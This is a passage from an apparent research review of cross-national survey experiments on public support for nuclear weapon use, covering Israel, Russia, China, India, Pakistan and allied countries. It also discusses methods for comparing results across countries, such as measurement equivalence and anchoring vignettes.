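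Military service is one possible source of national differences that the same team examined separately. In *Inconstant Care* (2023), Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel on a commander's choice between protecting soldiers and protecting foreign civilians. They tested three possible reasons for shifting the danger onto civilians:

- self-interest, because the respondent or a relative might have to fight
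- a belief that the soldiers never agreed to take the risk
- nationalism

Israel drafts most of its young Jewish citizens, while Britain and the United States rely on volunteers. The first two reasons therefore predict that Israelis will be more protective of their soldiers, and so would stronger nationalism. National averages can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to compare people within each country or change the soldiers' circumstances in the story.

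Conscription also can't be the whole reason for the Israeli result in the terrorism scenario, where the lives at stake belonged to civilians.

### Israelis under threat

Evidence on Israeli opinion was thin when the four-country study came out. It was the only study of Israeli views mentioned in a review of the field for the Stanton Foundation (2021). But the political scientist Doreen Horschig had also run experiments in Israel and the United States to study when people become more willing to endorse a preemptive nuclear strike, one that hits an enemy before it can attack (*An Illusional Nuclear Taboo*, 2021).

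Fear of death may partly explain support for nuclear strikes. Horschig drew on social psychology as well as international relations, and one theory in psychology is that people who are thinking about death cling more to their own group and its values and become more hostile to outsiders. A reminder of death gives respondents no information about whether a strike would work or how many people it would kill, so if it changed their answers, part of the support would come from their state of mind rather than the merits of the strike.

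If the theory holds for nuclear strikes, it could explain why Israel ranks highest even if Israelis' values are no different. People who live with rocket attacks and bomb shelters are often reminded of death. But they might also get used to the danger, in which case the theory would explain much less.

According to Horschig's article in Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, the Israeli survey included Arab citizens, whom most studies leave out. Arab citizens tend to be much more reluctant to use force, but overall openness to nuclear weapons was high even with them in the sample.

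Leaving out Arab Israelis, who are about a fifth of the population, could easily distort a comparison between countries. If, hypothetically, 60% of Jewish Israelis and 30% of Arab Israelis supported a strike, a survey of all Israelis would find 54% support and a survey of Jewish Israelis alone would find 60%. That six-point difference, due only to who was surveyed, could be a large part of the gap between Israel and the United States.

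These Israeli answers all predate October 7, 2023, when Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The imaginary attack that would kill 3,000 compatriots must have felt more remote then than it would now. If fear of death raises support, Israelis have likely become more willing to use nuclear weapons since then, at least for a time, and the gap between them and the British may have grown. War could also have the opposite effect on some people, for example by making them trust their leaders less. The 2022 ranking is good evidence about Israelis before the attack, and anyone who uses it as a baseline should state its date.

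### Disliking the weapon and backing the strike

The near-majority support for using nuclear weapons in Britain and France seems at odds with ordinary opinion polls. Morning Consult (2022) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of several countries allied with the United States, in July in Britain and in August elsewhere, and found overwhelmingly negative views of nuclear weapons. The British and French were more likely than the others to see benefits, perhaps because their own countries have nuclear weapons.

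Pelopidas and Egeland (2023) discuss inconsistencies of this kind in *Thinking about What People Think about Nuclear Weapons*, a response to *Kettles of Hawks*. They argue that different survey techniques measure different layers of opinion, each real in its own way, and that the right technique depends on what a researcher wants to know. Dill and colleagues published a reply the same year.

Pelopidas and Egeland's argument is convincing, because a person can sincerely wish that nuclear weapons did not exist and also choose one when a story offers it as the best way to stop a terrorist attack. The general question is a better guide to whether Britons would vote for disarmament, while the scenario is a better guide to what they would say in a similar crisis if they had only the facts in the story. Neither answer is more genuine than the other. But the argument doesn't undermine the ranking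 of the four countries, because Dill and colleagues used the same technique in all of them. It would do so only if the technique measured a different kind of opinion in Britain than in Israel, for example because Israelis found the story more lifelike.

A prime minister would decide whether Britain used nuclear weapons, but public opinion may influence politicians and officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on members of the UK Parliament and government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against an adversary that had none. It also affected whether they thought their national leaders would order a strike.

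The officials were also answering a survey, but the result suggests that the British public's reluctance matters somewhat in practice. If public opinion partly influences officials, low support makes them less likely to back a strike. Higher support would make them more likely to back one, and in a crisis where a nuclear strike had a clear military advantage, they might learn that about half of the country was in favor.

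## Evidence from Russia, Asia and countries under the nuclear umbrella

Survey respondents in the United States, Britain, Israel and France mostly read about enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, researchers have tended to ask about wars that people there fear, including several against a nuclear power. They have also surveyed people in countries without nuclear weapons, who can only judge what the United States should do with its own. Percentages from Russia, Pakistan or Japan therefore often measure something different from American ones.

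### Russians and a war they are losing

For *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (2023), Smetana and Onderco surveyed a representative sample of about 1,500 Russians in 2021. Respondents read a story in which Russia is close to losing a war with NATO in the Baltic states and its leaders consider a limited strike to shock NATO into stopping. Some respondents read about a nuclear strike and others about the same strike with conventional weapons. Russians were significantly more averse to the nuclear strike, and 28% would have agreed with their government's decision to use a nuclear weapon.

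Smetana and Onderco surveyed Russians again in June 2024, more than two years into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and reported the results in *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). The Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation, polled 1,600 adults in 50 regions for the study. Of these, 29% agreed with a nuclear strike on a NATO base in Poland if the alternative was defeat in the Baltics, and 28% agreed with one on a military target in Ukraine if the alternative was losing Crimea. A larger share, 36%, agreed with a nuclear explosion over the Black Sea meant only as a demonstration.

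The result for Ukraine is the most revealing because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed state has promised to use its own to defend it. If Russians mainly feared retaliation, many more should have accepted a strike on Ukraine than on Poland, but they didn't. Some may have expected NATO to respond anyway or worried about radiation close to home, so the result doesn't prove that they objected on moral grounds.

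Support may have been less stable since 2021 than it appears. If about 500 people read each version, the 95% margin on the change between the two surveys is roughly ±6 points, so support could have risen by four or five points without the surveys detecting it. By the same calculation, the 7-point gap between the demonstration and the strike on Poland is only slightly larger than chance could explain. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, an announcement of the journal version, also describes opinion as stable and says the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

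Ordinary polls suggest that Russian opinion is less settled. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites a Levada poll in which 29% of Russians thought using nuclear weapons in the Ukrainian conflict would be justified and 56% did not. Russia Matters' *Majority of Russians Favor Talks to End Ukraine War* reports a Levada poll in which the share who thought it would be justified had risen to about a third. A sociologist in Russia.Post's *The Use of Nuclear Weapons No Longer Seems Unthinkable in Russia* (2024) connects changing views with the country's militarization.

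But many people who answer "justified" in a simpler poll may be thinking of retaliation. Dina Smeltz of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports a survey that separated retaliation from first use. Only 3% of Russians said that using a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine would be justified, 23% said it would be if the other side used one first, and 69% said it never would be. Even so, 28% accepted a first strike when Crimea was at stake. Like the Americans who ruled out first use in 2010, some Russians seem to reject it in general but accept it in a particular war.

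Support among Russians, at 28%, was much lower than among Americans, roughly 60% of whom would approve of destroying an Iranian city. The gap probably reflects some real difference, because the enemy has no nuclear weapons in either scenario and the Russians were judging a strike on a military target, which ought to be easier to accept. But the stakes also differed. Americans could save 20,000 soldiers, while Russians could keep a piece of territory in a war that was actually going on next door.

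### If people hide their views

Russians who dislike the government may not want to tell an interviewer so. This would most likely make support look too high, because Smetana and Onderco asked whether people would agree with a decision by their government, and yes is the safe answer. About 71% still said no, so if fear distorted the answers, true support was probably below 29%.

The opposite error is also possible, because some people may privately want a strike and be ashamed to admit it. Nervous respondents also had no clear official line to repeat. Smetana and Onderco describe the Kremlin's statements as fairly careful, while commentators on Russian television were much more aggressive.

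Concealment does less damage to treatment effects than to levels of support:

reported support = true support + concealment error

An error that is the same in two versions of a story cancels out when one percentage is subtracted from the other. Suppose fear added 10 points to every Russian figure. True support would then be 19% for the strike on Poland and 26% for the demonstration, but the gap would still be 7 points. The error would not cancel out in a comparison between Russians and Americans, or between Russians and a language model.

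The best available test is a 2022 study, which Schwartz cites and co-authored, that looked for people giving socially acceptable answers instead of honest ones. It found no sign of this for nuclear weapons, though it did for chemical ones. But embarrassment in an anonymous online survey is a much milder pressure than fear of the state. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether Russians or Chinese people conceal their views on nuclear use.

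Researchers could use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their support for a nuclear strike. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a statement in favour of a nuclear strike. If the first group agrees with 1.60 statements on average and the second with 1.95, the difference implies that about 35% of people support the strike, without any individual revealing their opinion on it. If only 29% supported it when asked directly, about 6% were hiding their support.

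This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 800 people in each half and a standard deviation of about one statement in their answers, the margin of error would be about ±10 points, so even a survey as large as the 2024 one could easily miss a 6-point difference.

### A missing question in China

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Foreign Policy's *China's Nuclear Taboo Isn't as Strong as It Seems* reports that new research casts doubt on the common belief that the taboo is strongest in China. That belief comes partly from some scholars' view that Confucian culture favours moderation in war. Lawfare also lists China among the countries where experiments found that a majority or near-majority would support nuclear use by their own government if it worked better or saved soldiers' lives. That finding is too vague to serve as a baseline, but it contradicts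 the idea that the Chinese public is uniquely restrained.

In 2021, Naomi Egel and Lincoln Hines published an online survey of Chinese views on nuclear weapons, one of the few studies of a public outside the Western democracies. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog (2026) cite it in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, along with studies of other countries, to support the claim that people think about nuclear weapons mainly in terms of protecting themselves and their families.

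Sukin and colleagues surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries in June 2023, including 1,020 in China. They asked respondents outside China whether they would approve of American nuclear strikes and of building more weapons in their own country. They left these questions out in China because of sampling limits and the subject's political sensitivity.

They did ask Chinese respondents whether using nuclear weapons can be morally justified. Only 28% strongly disagreed, compared with 38% of Americans and 45% of the whole sample. Fear of contradicting the government probably doesn't explain the low Chinese figure, because China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first gave cautious respondents more reason to condemn nuclear use than to defend it. But the question didn't specify a war or a target, and the American results show that answers can shift a lot when a scenario does.

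### India and Pakistan

The best new evidence comes from South Asia, where two nuclear-armed neighbours have fought repeatedly. An earlier and often cited paper, *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia* (Clary, Lalwani and Siddiqui, 2021), reports a survey of 1,823 people in Pakistani Punjab on how their country should react to a provocation. Respondents favoured escalation, but the researchers did not ask about a nuclear attack.

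In a 2016 experiment by Valentino and Sagan, just over half of Indian respondents were willing to use nuclear weapons against a terrorist group based in Pakistan. In 2021, Schwartz surveyed more than 650 Indians online about a hypothetical strike that had already destroyed an underground Islamic State nuclear laboratory and unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. When India had launched the strike, 55.7% approved. The sample matched the Indian population only on age, so this figure is a rough estimate of national opinion.

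Koch, Karl and Wells (2026), in *Testing the Firebreak*, asked Indians and Pakistanis about a hypothetical war between their countries. In early 2023, interviewers visited 2,000 adults in Pakistan and phoned 4,155 in India. In the scenario, the rival attacked a military base in Kashmir, the region that both countries claim, and the respondent's own army fought back. The rival then bombed a base in the respondent's homeland with either a conventional weapon or a low-yield nuclear one. "Low-yield" usually means an explosive power of 10 kilotons or less, compared with 15 for the Hiroshima bomb.

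Respondents then chose how their country should strike back. Some could choose only between a conventional and a low-yield nuclear strike, while others could also choose a high-yield nuclear strike that would kill several times as many people. Those with three options answered as follows:

| Respondents | Rival's first strike | Conventional reply | Low-yield nuclear reply | High-yield nuclear reply |
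|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistanis | Conventional | 51% | 38% | 12% |
| Pakistanis | Low-yield nuclear | 24% | 45% | 31% |
| Indians | Either | About 30% | About 40% | 28–32% |

About half of Pakistanis were willing to use nuclear weapons first, and three-quarters were willing to use them after a nuclear attack. Around 70% of Indians chose to respond with nuclear weapons, and it made little difference whether Pakistan had already used them. Pakistan has built small nuclear weapons partly because India may find a threat to use them more believable than a threat to use larger ones, and so be more likely to hold back. The survey answers give little reason to think the Indian public would demand caution.

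Support is far higher than in Russia, even though the enemy can retaliate. One likely reason is that respondents had to pick a weapon, even if they wanted talks or no response at all. In a Gallup Pakistan poll after the 2019 crisis, when India bombed a site inside Pakistan, most Pakistanis opposed using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers also made the nuclear option unusually easy to accept. They placed the targets in thinly populated areas so that the low-yield nuclear and conventional strikes would kill equal numbers. When those were the only two options, 59% of Indians and 61% of Pakistanis chose the nuclear one. In the Iran experiment, by contrast, conventional bombing was more popular among Americans when the death tolls were equal. The wording may have contributed to support for the nuclear option, since the Urdu term meant something like "light-weight or small atomic weapons",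 which sounds milder than most descriptions of a nuclear bomb.

Another problem is that the estimated drop of about 26 points in Pakistani support for a conventional reply may be too large. Koch and her colleagues based their main results on respondents who correctly recalled which weapon the rival had used. Pakistanis were much better at remembering a nuclear attack than a conventional one, perhaps because they expect India to use nuclear weapons. The people who passed the memory test after each version may therefore have differed in other ways, which would undo some of the benefit of random assignment. The researchers report that their main findings also hold in the full sample, so the direction of the effect is fairly reliable.

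In both India and Pakistan, people who felt far more warmly towards their compatriots than towards the rival's citizens were more likely to choose the high-yield strike, which fits what Dill and colleagues found about partiality. Their extra support disappeared when the researchers described the fireball, burns and radiation. The description had little effect on the samples as a whole. It moved about 5% of Indians from a high-yield to a conventional response, and only when Pakistan's attack had been conventional. Pakistanis showed no similar change.

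India and Pakistan fought again for four days in May 2025, and nobody knows how that changed opinion. Koch has since compared these results with matching experiments in the United States and Britain. In an abstract on the website of Stanford FSI, an international studies institute, she reports that in three of the four countries people were more willing to use nuclear weapons if the enemy had used them first. In all four, more people preferred a smaller nuclear response than a larger one.

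### Judging an ally's strike

A nuclear umbrella is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States has made this promise to Germany, Japan and South Korea. When people in these countries approve of a nuclear strike in a survey, it is usually one that an American president would order and American forces would carry out. They carry less of the responsibility than Americans would, and may see the strike as the United States keeping its promise. They may also have more to fear, since the war would probably be fought in or near their own territory.

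Schwartz's experiments come closest to measuring how much the attacker's identity matters. Between 200 and 450 people judged each attacker, so the 95% margins below are approximate.

| Respondents | Target | Approve if their own country strikes | Approve if a friendly country strikes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Islamic State laboratory | 53.8% | 54.3% (France) | −0.5 ± 10 |
| Americans | Iranian city | 53.7% | 48.9% (Israel) | 4.8 ± 7 |
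| Indians | Islamic State laboratory | 55.7% | 54.5% (United States) | 1.2 ± 9 |

Schwartz had preregistered the prediction that people would be harsher on allies, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the small gaps. American approval was 14 points lower when Russia destroyed the laboratory than when the United States did, and 10 points lower when Pakistan did. The margins of error in the table allow for a real difference of several points between approval of a strike by one's own country and approval of one by an ally. Both publics also live in countries with nuclear weapons, and whether Germans or Koreans would treat the two kinds of strike as equivalent is unknown.

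Sukin and colleagues ran a general survey, not an experiment, in 24 countries. In most of them, they asked about American nuclear use on behalf of an ally. In 20 of the countries, between 62% and 87% of respondents approved of an American nuclear response to a nuclear attack. After a conventional attack, approval ranged from 30% to 67% and exceeded half in 13 of the 20.

The country being attacked was not the same everywhere, which makes a ranking risky. South Koreans, Brazilians and Nigerians considered a Russian attack on a NATO member, Australians a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and Egyptians an Iranian attack on Saudi Arabia. Only Indians, Indonesians and Japanese imagined an attack on their own country:

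| Country under attack | Approve of US nuclear use after a nuclear attack | After a conventional attack |
|---|---|---|
| India | 54% | 43% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 54% |
| Japan | 77% | 59% |

Sukin and colleagues also found that 57% of Japanese respondents strongly reject the idea that nuclear use can be moral. If 57% hold that view and 77% approve of American retaliation, at least 34% must do both. They may think a strike can be wrong and still necessary, or the moral question may have made them think of Hiroshima and the retaliation question of North Korea.

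In 2023, Cheng and colleagues published an experiment on the nuclear taboo in Japan. Sukin and colleagues list it with the American and European experiments that found surprisingly high support for nuclear strikes. They also cite *Under the Umbrella* (Allison, Herzog and Ko, 2022), a study of public opinion in nuclear crises involving allies, as evidence that opposition to nuclear use often depends on self-interest.

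South Koreans seem more cautious about striking first. In a 2020 experiment by Lauren Sukin, most people in both South Korea and the United States opposed using nuclear weapons first against North Korea or Russia, even after the enemy threatened to use its own. Schwartz considers this a fairly easy test of restraint because both enemies could retaliate, but the enemy South Koreans would realistically face could do so too.

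### Hosting, building and banning

Much of the public opinion on nuclear weapons is about owning them, and tells us very little about support for using them. The clearest example comes from Germany and the Netherlands, which both host American nuclear bombs. Onderco, Smetana and Etienne found that after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, opinion in both countries moved from opposing these deployments to supporting them. A German who wants the bombs to stay may hope that they will prevent a nuclear war. Smetana and Onderco have also compared the views of German citizens and members of parliament. IGCC, a University of California research institute, has published a summary of research on gaps between elites and the public. That research found neither group enthusiastic about using nuclear weapons.

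South Korea has a similar split. In the 24-country survey, 69% of South Koreans would approve if their government built nuclear weapons. Approval was higher in Saudi Arabia (79%) and Egypt (85%). In India, which already has nuclear weapons, 75% would approve of building more, compared with about a third of Americans and Britons. The Stimson Center's *Confidence and Nationalism in Modi's India* also found large majorities for nuclear superiority. Although Indians were much more likely than Americans to want a larger arsenal, the two publics approved of a strike by their own country at almost the same rate in Schwartz's laboratory scenario.

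Large majorities in all 24 countries also supported the UN treaty that would ban nuclear weapons. Support averaged 75% in countries with an American security guarantee and 77% in non-nuclear countries without one.

### Who has been left out

The countries below have at least one experiment on nuclear use. The figures are not a ranking, because the scenarios and questions differ.

| Country | Whose strike, and against whom | Main result |
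|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France, Israel | Their own, mostly against enemies without nuclear weapons | A majority or close to it when the nuclear weapon works better (Dill and colleagues) |
| Russia | Its own, against NATO or Ukraine | 28–29% agree; 36% for a demonstration (Smetana and Onderco) |
| India | Its own, against a terrorist laboratory | 56% approve (Schwartz) |
| India | Its own, against Pakistan after a conventional attack | About 70% choose a nuclear reply (Koch and colleagues) |
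| Pakistan | Its own, against India after a conventional attack | About 50% choose a nuclear reply (Koch and colleagues) |
| China | Its own | A majority or near-majority, with no exact figure (Lawfare) |
| South Korea | First use against North Korea | Most oppose it (Sukin's 2020 experiment) |
| Japan | A test of the nuclear taboo | Grouped with studies that found high support (Sukin and colleagues) |

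Slightly under half of the world's people live in these countries, most of them in India or China. The largest countries that seem to have no experiment on nuclear use are Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Mexico, Egypt and the Philippines. Sukin and colleagues did ask Indonesians, Nigerians, Brazilians, Mexicans and Egyptians about an American strike. Their survey did not cover Bangladesh, Ethiopia or the Philippines, and it also left out Iran, whose citizens are the hypothetical victims in the best-known experiment.

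## How much of the difference between countries is real

Two surveys can report different levels of support for a nuclear strike even when the two publics think alike. The researchers may have described different wars or named different enemies. A translator may have picked a milder word, one sample may have included more graduates, or a war may have broken out between the two surveys. The gap between two published percentages can reflect any of these differences as well as a real difference between the publics.

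### Splitting a gap

The scenario is the easiest of these to separate out. Suppose that country X shows 50% support in scenario A and country Y shows 30% in scenario B. The gap is 20 points, but both the country and the scenario have changed. To separate them, someone has to ask people in Y about scenario A. If 45% of them support the strike, then

50 − 30 = (50 − 45) + (45 − 30) = 5 + 15

The two publics differed by five points when both read scenario A, so that part of the gap is due to the country. The other 15 points are due to the scenario, because they are the difference between the same public's answers to two scenarios.

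Written generally:

support = baseline + country term + scenario term + interaction

With Y and scenario B as the starting point, the terms are:

- **Baseline:** support in Y in scenario B, here 30%.
- **Country term:** how much higher support is in X than in Y when both read scenario B.
- **Scenario term:** how much higher support is in A than in B among people in Y.
- **Interaction:** how much more, or less, the move from B to A raises support in X than in Y.

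If the interaction is zero, X would show 35% in scenario B, and the split is 5 and 15 whichever scenario is used for the comparison. But suppose X actually shows 42% in scenario B:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Effect of the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Country Y | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Gap between countries | 5 points | 12 points | |

The interaction is now 8 − 15 = −7, and the sum is 30 + 12 + 15 − 7 = 50. The country accounts for 5 of the 20 points in scenario A and 12 in scenario B. Both splits are correct, because the two publics are closer together in scenario A than in scenario B. Averaging the splits gives 8.5 points for the country and 11.5 for the scenario, but the gap between the publics is not 8.5 points in either scenario.

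Most comparisons between nuclear surveys lack the figures needed to separate differences between countries from differences between questions. Nobody seems to have asked Russians whether they would bomb an Iranian city to save 20,000 soldiers, so we can't tell how much of the gap of about 30 points between them and Americans is real. Such gaps can be misleading. About 70% of Indians chose a nuclear reply in a war with Pakistan, while 54% of Americans approved of destroying a terrorist laboratory, a gap of about 16 points. When Schwartz asked both publics about the laboratory, their approval differed by only two points.

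Dill and colleagues avoided the problem by running the same experiment in all four of their countries. Britons were consistently the least supportive, so at least the direction of the British difference does not seem to depend on the scenario.

### The enemy's name

Even with identical wording, a story about a war with Iran describes a graver danger to Israeli readers than to British ones, because Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities and most Britons have never had reason to fear Iran.

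Researchers can instead give each public an enemy that worries it about equally, but then the survey text differs between countries. Sukin and colleagues did something like this when they asked Australians about a Chinese attack on Taiwan and Egyptians about an Iranian attack on Saudi Arabia. But China has nuclear weapons and Iran does not, so Australians had a reason to hold back that Egyptians lacked.

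Whether to adjust for Israelis' fear of Iran depends on the purpose. That fear is relevant to predicting how they would react to a war with Iran, but it would distort a test of whether they are more willing than Britons to use nuclear weapons against a comparable threat.

Some researchers leave the enemy unnamed. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* tested this approach in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine, using stories about whether to go to war. About 20% of respondents thought of a particular country even though the researchers had encouraged them not to, but this made no detectable difference to the average treatment effects. Effects could change when the country they imagined contradicted the version they had read, such as when someone read that the enemy was a democracy but pictured a dictatorship. In a nuclear experiment, the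 equivalent would be picturing Russia after reading that the enemy has no nuclear weapons.

That result is reassuring about effects but provides little evidence about levels of support. If many Ukrainians read "a country" as Russia, their support for war could be higher in every version of the story without making the effects look unusual.

A better design would randomly assign respondents in each country to a story about either an enemy used in every country or the one their own public fears most, and ask them all to rate how threatening that enemy is. Researchers could then see how far the gap between Israelis and Britons shrinks among people who feel equally threatened. People in different countries may use the rating scale differently, though, which would make the comparison less reliable.

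### When the same answer means different things

Suppose two countries, X and Y, have identical levels of support for a strike. In both, people's true support, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. But people in X say "approve" once their support reaches 50, and people in Y only once it reaches 60. A survey would find 50% approval in X and 31% in Y, and the 19-point gap would come entirely from how people use the word "approve".

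*A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example of an economy that seems moderate to a Yemeni but may look destitute to a Kuwaiti. Measurement equivalence, the condition that a question measures the same thing in each country, fails in such cases.

To test for it, researchers ask several questions about the same attitude and fit a model to the answers. For each question in each country,

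answer = τ + λ × attitude + error

Here λ is how strongly answers to that question rise with the attitude, and τ is the answer to expect from someone whose attitude is zero. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement Invariance*, distinguish three levels of equivalence, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
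|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Whether the attitude has the same structure |
| Metric | Also λ | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also τ | Average levels of the attitude |

Suppose the translation used in Y has a harsher word for "nuclear strike", and everyone there answers half a point lower on a five-point scale. The answers still rise and fall with the attitude as they do in X, so λ is unchanged and only τ drops. Researchers could safely study which people in Y are more hawkish, but they would wrongly conclude that Y as a whole is less hawkish than X.

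To test for scalar equivalence, researchers fit the model twice, once with λ and τ free to differ between countries and once with both forced to be equal. They accept equivalence if the second version reproduces the answers almost as well. Gravelle, Reifler and Scotto (2017), in *The structure of foreign policy attitudes in transatlantic perspective*, did this with 14 questions that they put to about 14,000 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The questions passed narrowly. Forcing equality raised one measure of misfit from 0.051 to 0.078, where the usual limit is 0.08, and lowered one measure of fit from 0.985 to 0.919, where the usual minimum is 0.90.

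Gravelle and his co-authors could then compare averages, and they found that Germans were clearly less inclined than Americans towards military power, and Britons and the French modestly less. They warn that equivalence may have held because the four countries are rich democracies in the same alliance. Nothing in their result suggests that it would also hold between, say, France and Pakistan.

Scalar equivalence often fails, especially across many countries. Meitinger and colleagues point out that the standard test may be too strict, since it requires exactly equal values when small differences might not matter, and newer methods tolerate some difference. If the test isn't the problem, the concept may differ between cultures, a translation may be wrong, or the researchers may have sampled or interviewed people differently. The survey of India and Pakistan risked a translation problem because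 it used a mild Urdu term for a low-yield weapon, and it risked differences in sampling or interviewing because it mixed home visits with phone calls.

Sampling alone can create a gap between countries, for example if an Israeli survey leaves out Arab citizens. An online panel with too many graduates can also create one if graduates and other people disagree about a strike. Weighting the answers by education would correct this error, but Sukin and colleagues set their quotas only by age and gender. They surveyed all 24 countries in the same month, so differences in date don't affect their comparison. A gap between Americans surveyed in 2015 and Russians surveyed in 2024 could partly reflect nine years of news.

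Questions about nuclear weapons can pass the strictest test. Fialho's *Measuring Public Knowledge on Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War* found scalar equivalence for a scale of factual knowledge across eight European countries. But those questions have right answers, unlike questions about whether to approve of a strike. Nuclear experiments also tend to ask each person only one or two questions about the strike. With a single question, no statistical test can distinguish a low τ from a dovish public, so equivalence is an assumption for most of the percentages in this field.

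Questions about preference are probably safer than questions about approval for comparing countries. A person who chooses between a nuclear strike and an invasion doesn't have to decide how much support counts as approving. Some people are also more inclined than others to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, which can raise approval but doesn't favor either option in a choice. A bad translation can distort the answers to both kinds of question.

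### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed a way to correct for differences in how people use an answer scale. Respondents first rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several fictional people, each described in a short passage called an anchoring vignette. Unlike the vignettes in nuclear experiments, anchoring vignettes describe a person and are used to find out what a respondent means by each answer.

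The best demonstration that people in different countries can use the same answer scale differently comes from China and Mexico. In 2002, 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones were asked how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office, reported less say than the Chinese. Respondents also rated five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. The least powerful, Moses, could not vote, thought that nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves lower than Moses. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the fictional people, the Mexicans came out as having more say than the Chinese.

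The simplest version of the correction needs no statistics. With one fictional person, a respondent is below, level with or above that person, which makes three positions. Each additional person adds two more, so five give 11. A nuclear survey could describe a woman called Anna, who would use a nuclear weapon only if it saved thousands of her country's soldiers and killed few civilians, and ask how willing she is to use nuclear weapons, from 1 to 5:

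| | Own willingness | Anna's willingness | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent in X | 4 | 5 | Less willing than Anna |
| Respondent in Y | 3 | 2 | More willing than Anna |

The raw scores make the respondent in X look more hawkish. Measured against Anna, the respondent in Y is.

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the fictional characters. Someone violates it if they call Anna "very willing" but, perhaps out of embarrassment, call themselves "somewhat willing" when their views are identical to hers. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the character the same way, apart from random error. It would fail if Israelis imagined Anna's soldiers as teenage conscripts and Britons imagined them as professionals who had volunteered.

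These assumptions can fail even within one country. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011) tested them on older people in England who had rated their own memory and physical abilities. They rejected both assumptions, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental abilities. Attitudes to nuclear war are harder to describe objectively than the ability to climb stairs, so there is little reason to expect the assumptions to hold better for those attitudes.

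Anchoring vignettes also correct only for differences in how people use the answer options. They can't fix a question that people understood differently, so they would not have solved the problem of the mild Urdu term.

### Effects travel better than levels

Many of the problems above, such as respondents in Russia concealing their opinions, may distort answers to every version of a story about equally, which would leave the treatment effect unchanged. Treatment effects should therefore vary less across countries than levels of support do.

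The best evidence comes from outside nuclear research. In early 2023, political scientists repeated four well-known American experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each country. They kept the text, the questions and the dates the same. The experiments tested whether people:

- disapprove of leaders who make a threat and then back down
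- are less willing to attack a democracy than a dictatorship
- turn against torture on learning that international law forbids it
- treat foreign investors as the investors' home country treats theirs

Four experiments, each run in seven countries, produced 28 results. In 25 of them, the effect was statistically significant and in the expected direction. None of the other three showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The clearest exception was in India, where it made no difference whether the target was a democracy.

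This is strong evidence for the direction of the effects but much weaker evidence for their size. Averaged over the seven countries, two of the effects were about half as large as in the original American studies, and another was about two-thirds as large. The samples were too small to show reliably whether an effect was larger in one country than in another.

Differences in how people use answer scales are another reason not to trust the sizes of measured effects. In the bell-curve example, suppose a change in the story raises everyone's true support by 10. In a country where people say "approve" from 50 upwards, approval rises from 50% to 69%. In a country where they say it only from 80 upwards, approval rises from 7% to 16%. The same change in attitude therefore produces a measured effect of 19 percentage points in the first country and 9 in the second.

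The researchers had also chosen experiments that they expected to work everywhere. In an extension of the first one, they separately measured how people judge a leader for making a military threat at all. Making a threat had a positive effect on people's judgments in three countries, a negative effect in two and no effect in two, because hawks reward belligerence and doves punish it. An average effect like this depends on how many hawks and doves a country has, so it can be positive in one country and negative in another even if hawks everywhere think alike.

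The effect of a change in a nuclear experiment is more likely to hold across countries if nearly everyone reacts to it in the same direction. Probably few people prefer a strike that is less likely to work, and support rose with effectiveness in all four countries that Dill and colleagues studied. It is slightly riskier to generalize about the effect of higher civilian deaths, since a person who wants revenge may not mind them. The effect of the enemy having already used a nuclear weapon has generalized least well so far, as it was large among Pakistanis and very small among Indians.

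Levels of support do seem to vary more between countries. *Cyber Scares and Prophylactic Policies* describes experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel on whether reading about different kinds of terrorist attack changes support for government surveillance. Neither the type of attack nor whether it killed anyone affected support, but Israelis were generally more favourable to surveillance in every version. Some of this may come from how Israelis answer surveys. But it is consistent with their ranking highest in support for nuclear strikes, and suggests that this support may be part of a broader readiness to accept harsh security measures.

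### Why publics might really differ

If a gap between countries remains after better sampling, careful translation and the use of a common scenario, it might be explained by differences in threat, experience of war, possession of nuclear weapons, politics or moral values, though none of these fits the known cases neatly.

Living under threat may not fully explain why Israelis are more hawkish than Britons. Arab citizens of Israel live within range of the same missiles but, according to Inkstick, tend to be much more reluctant to use force. Either they see the danger differently or something besides danger affects their views.

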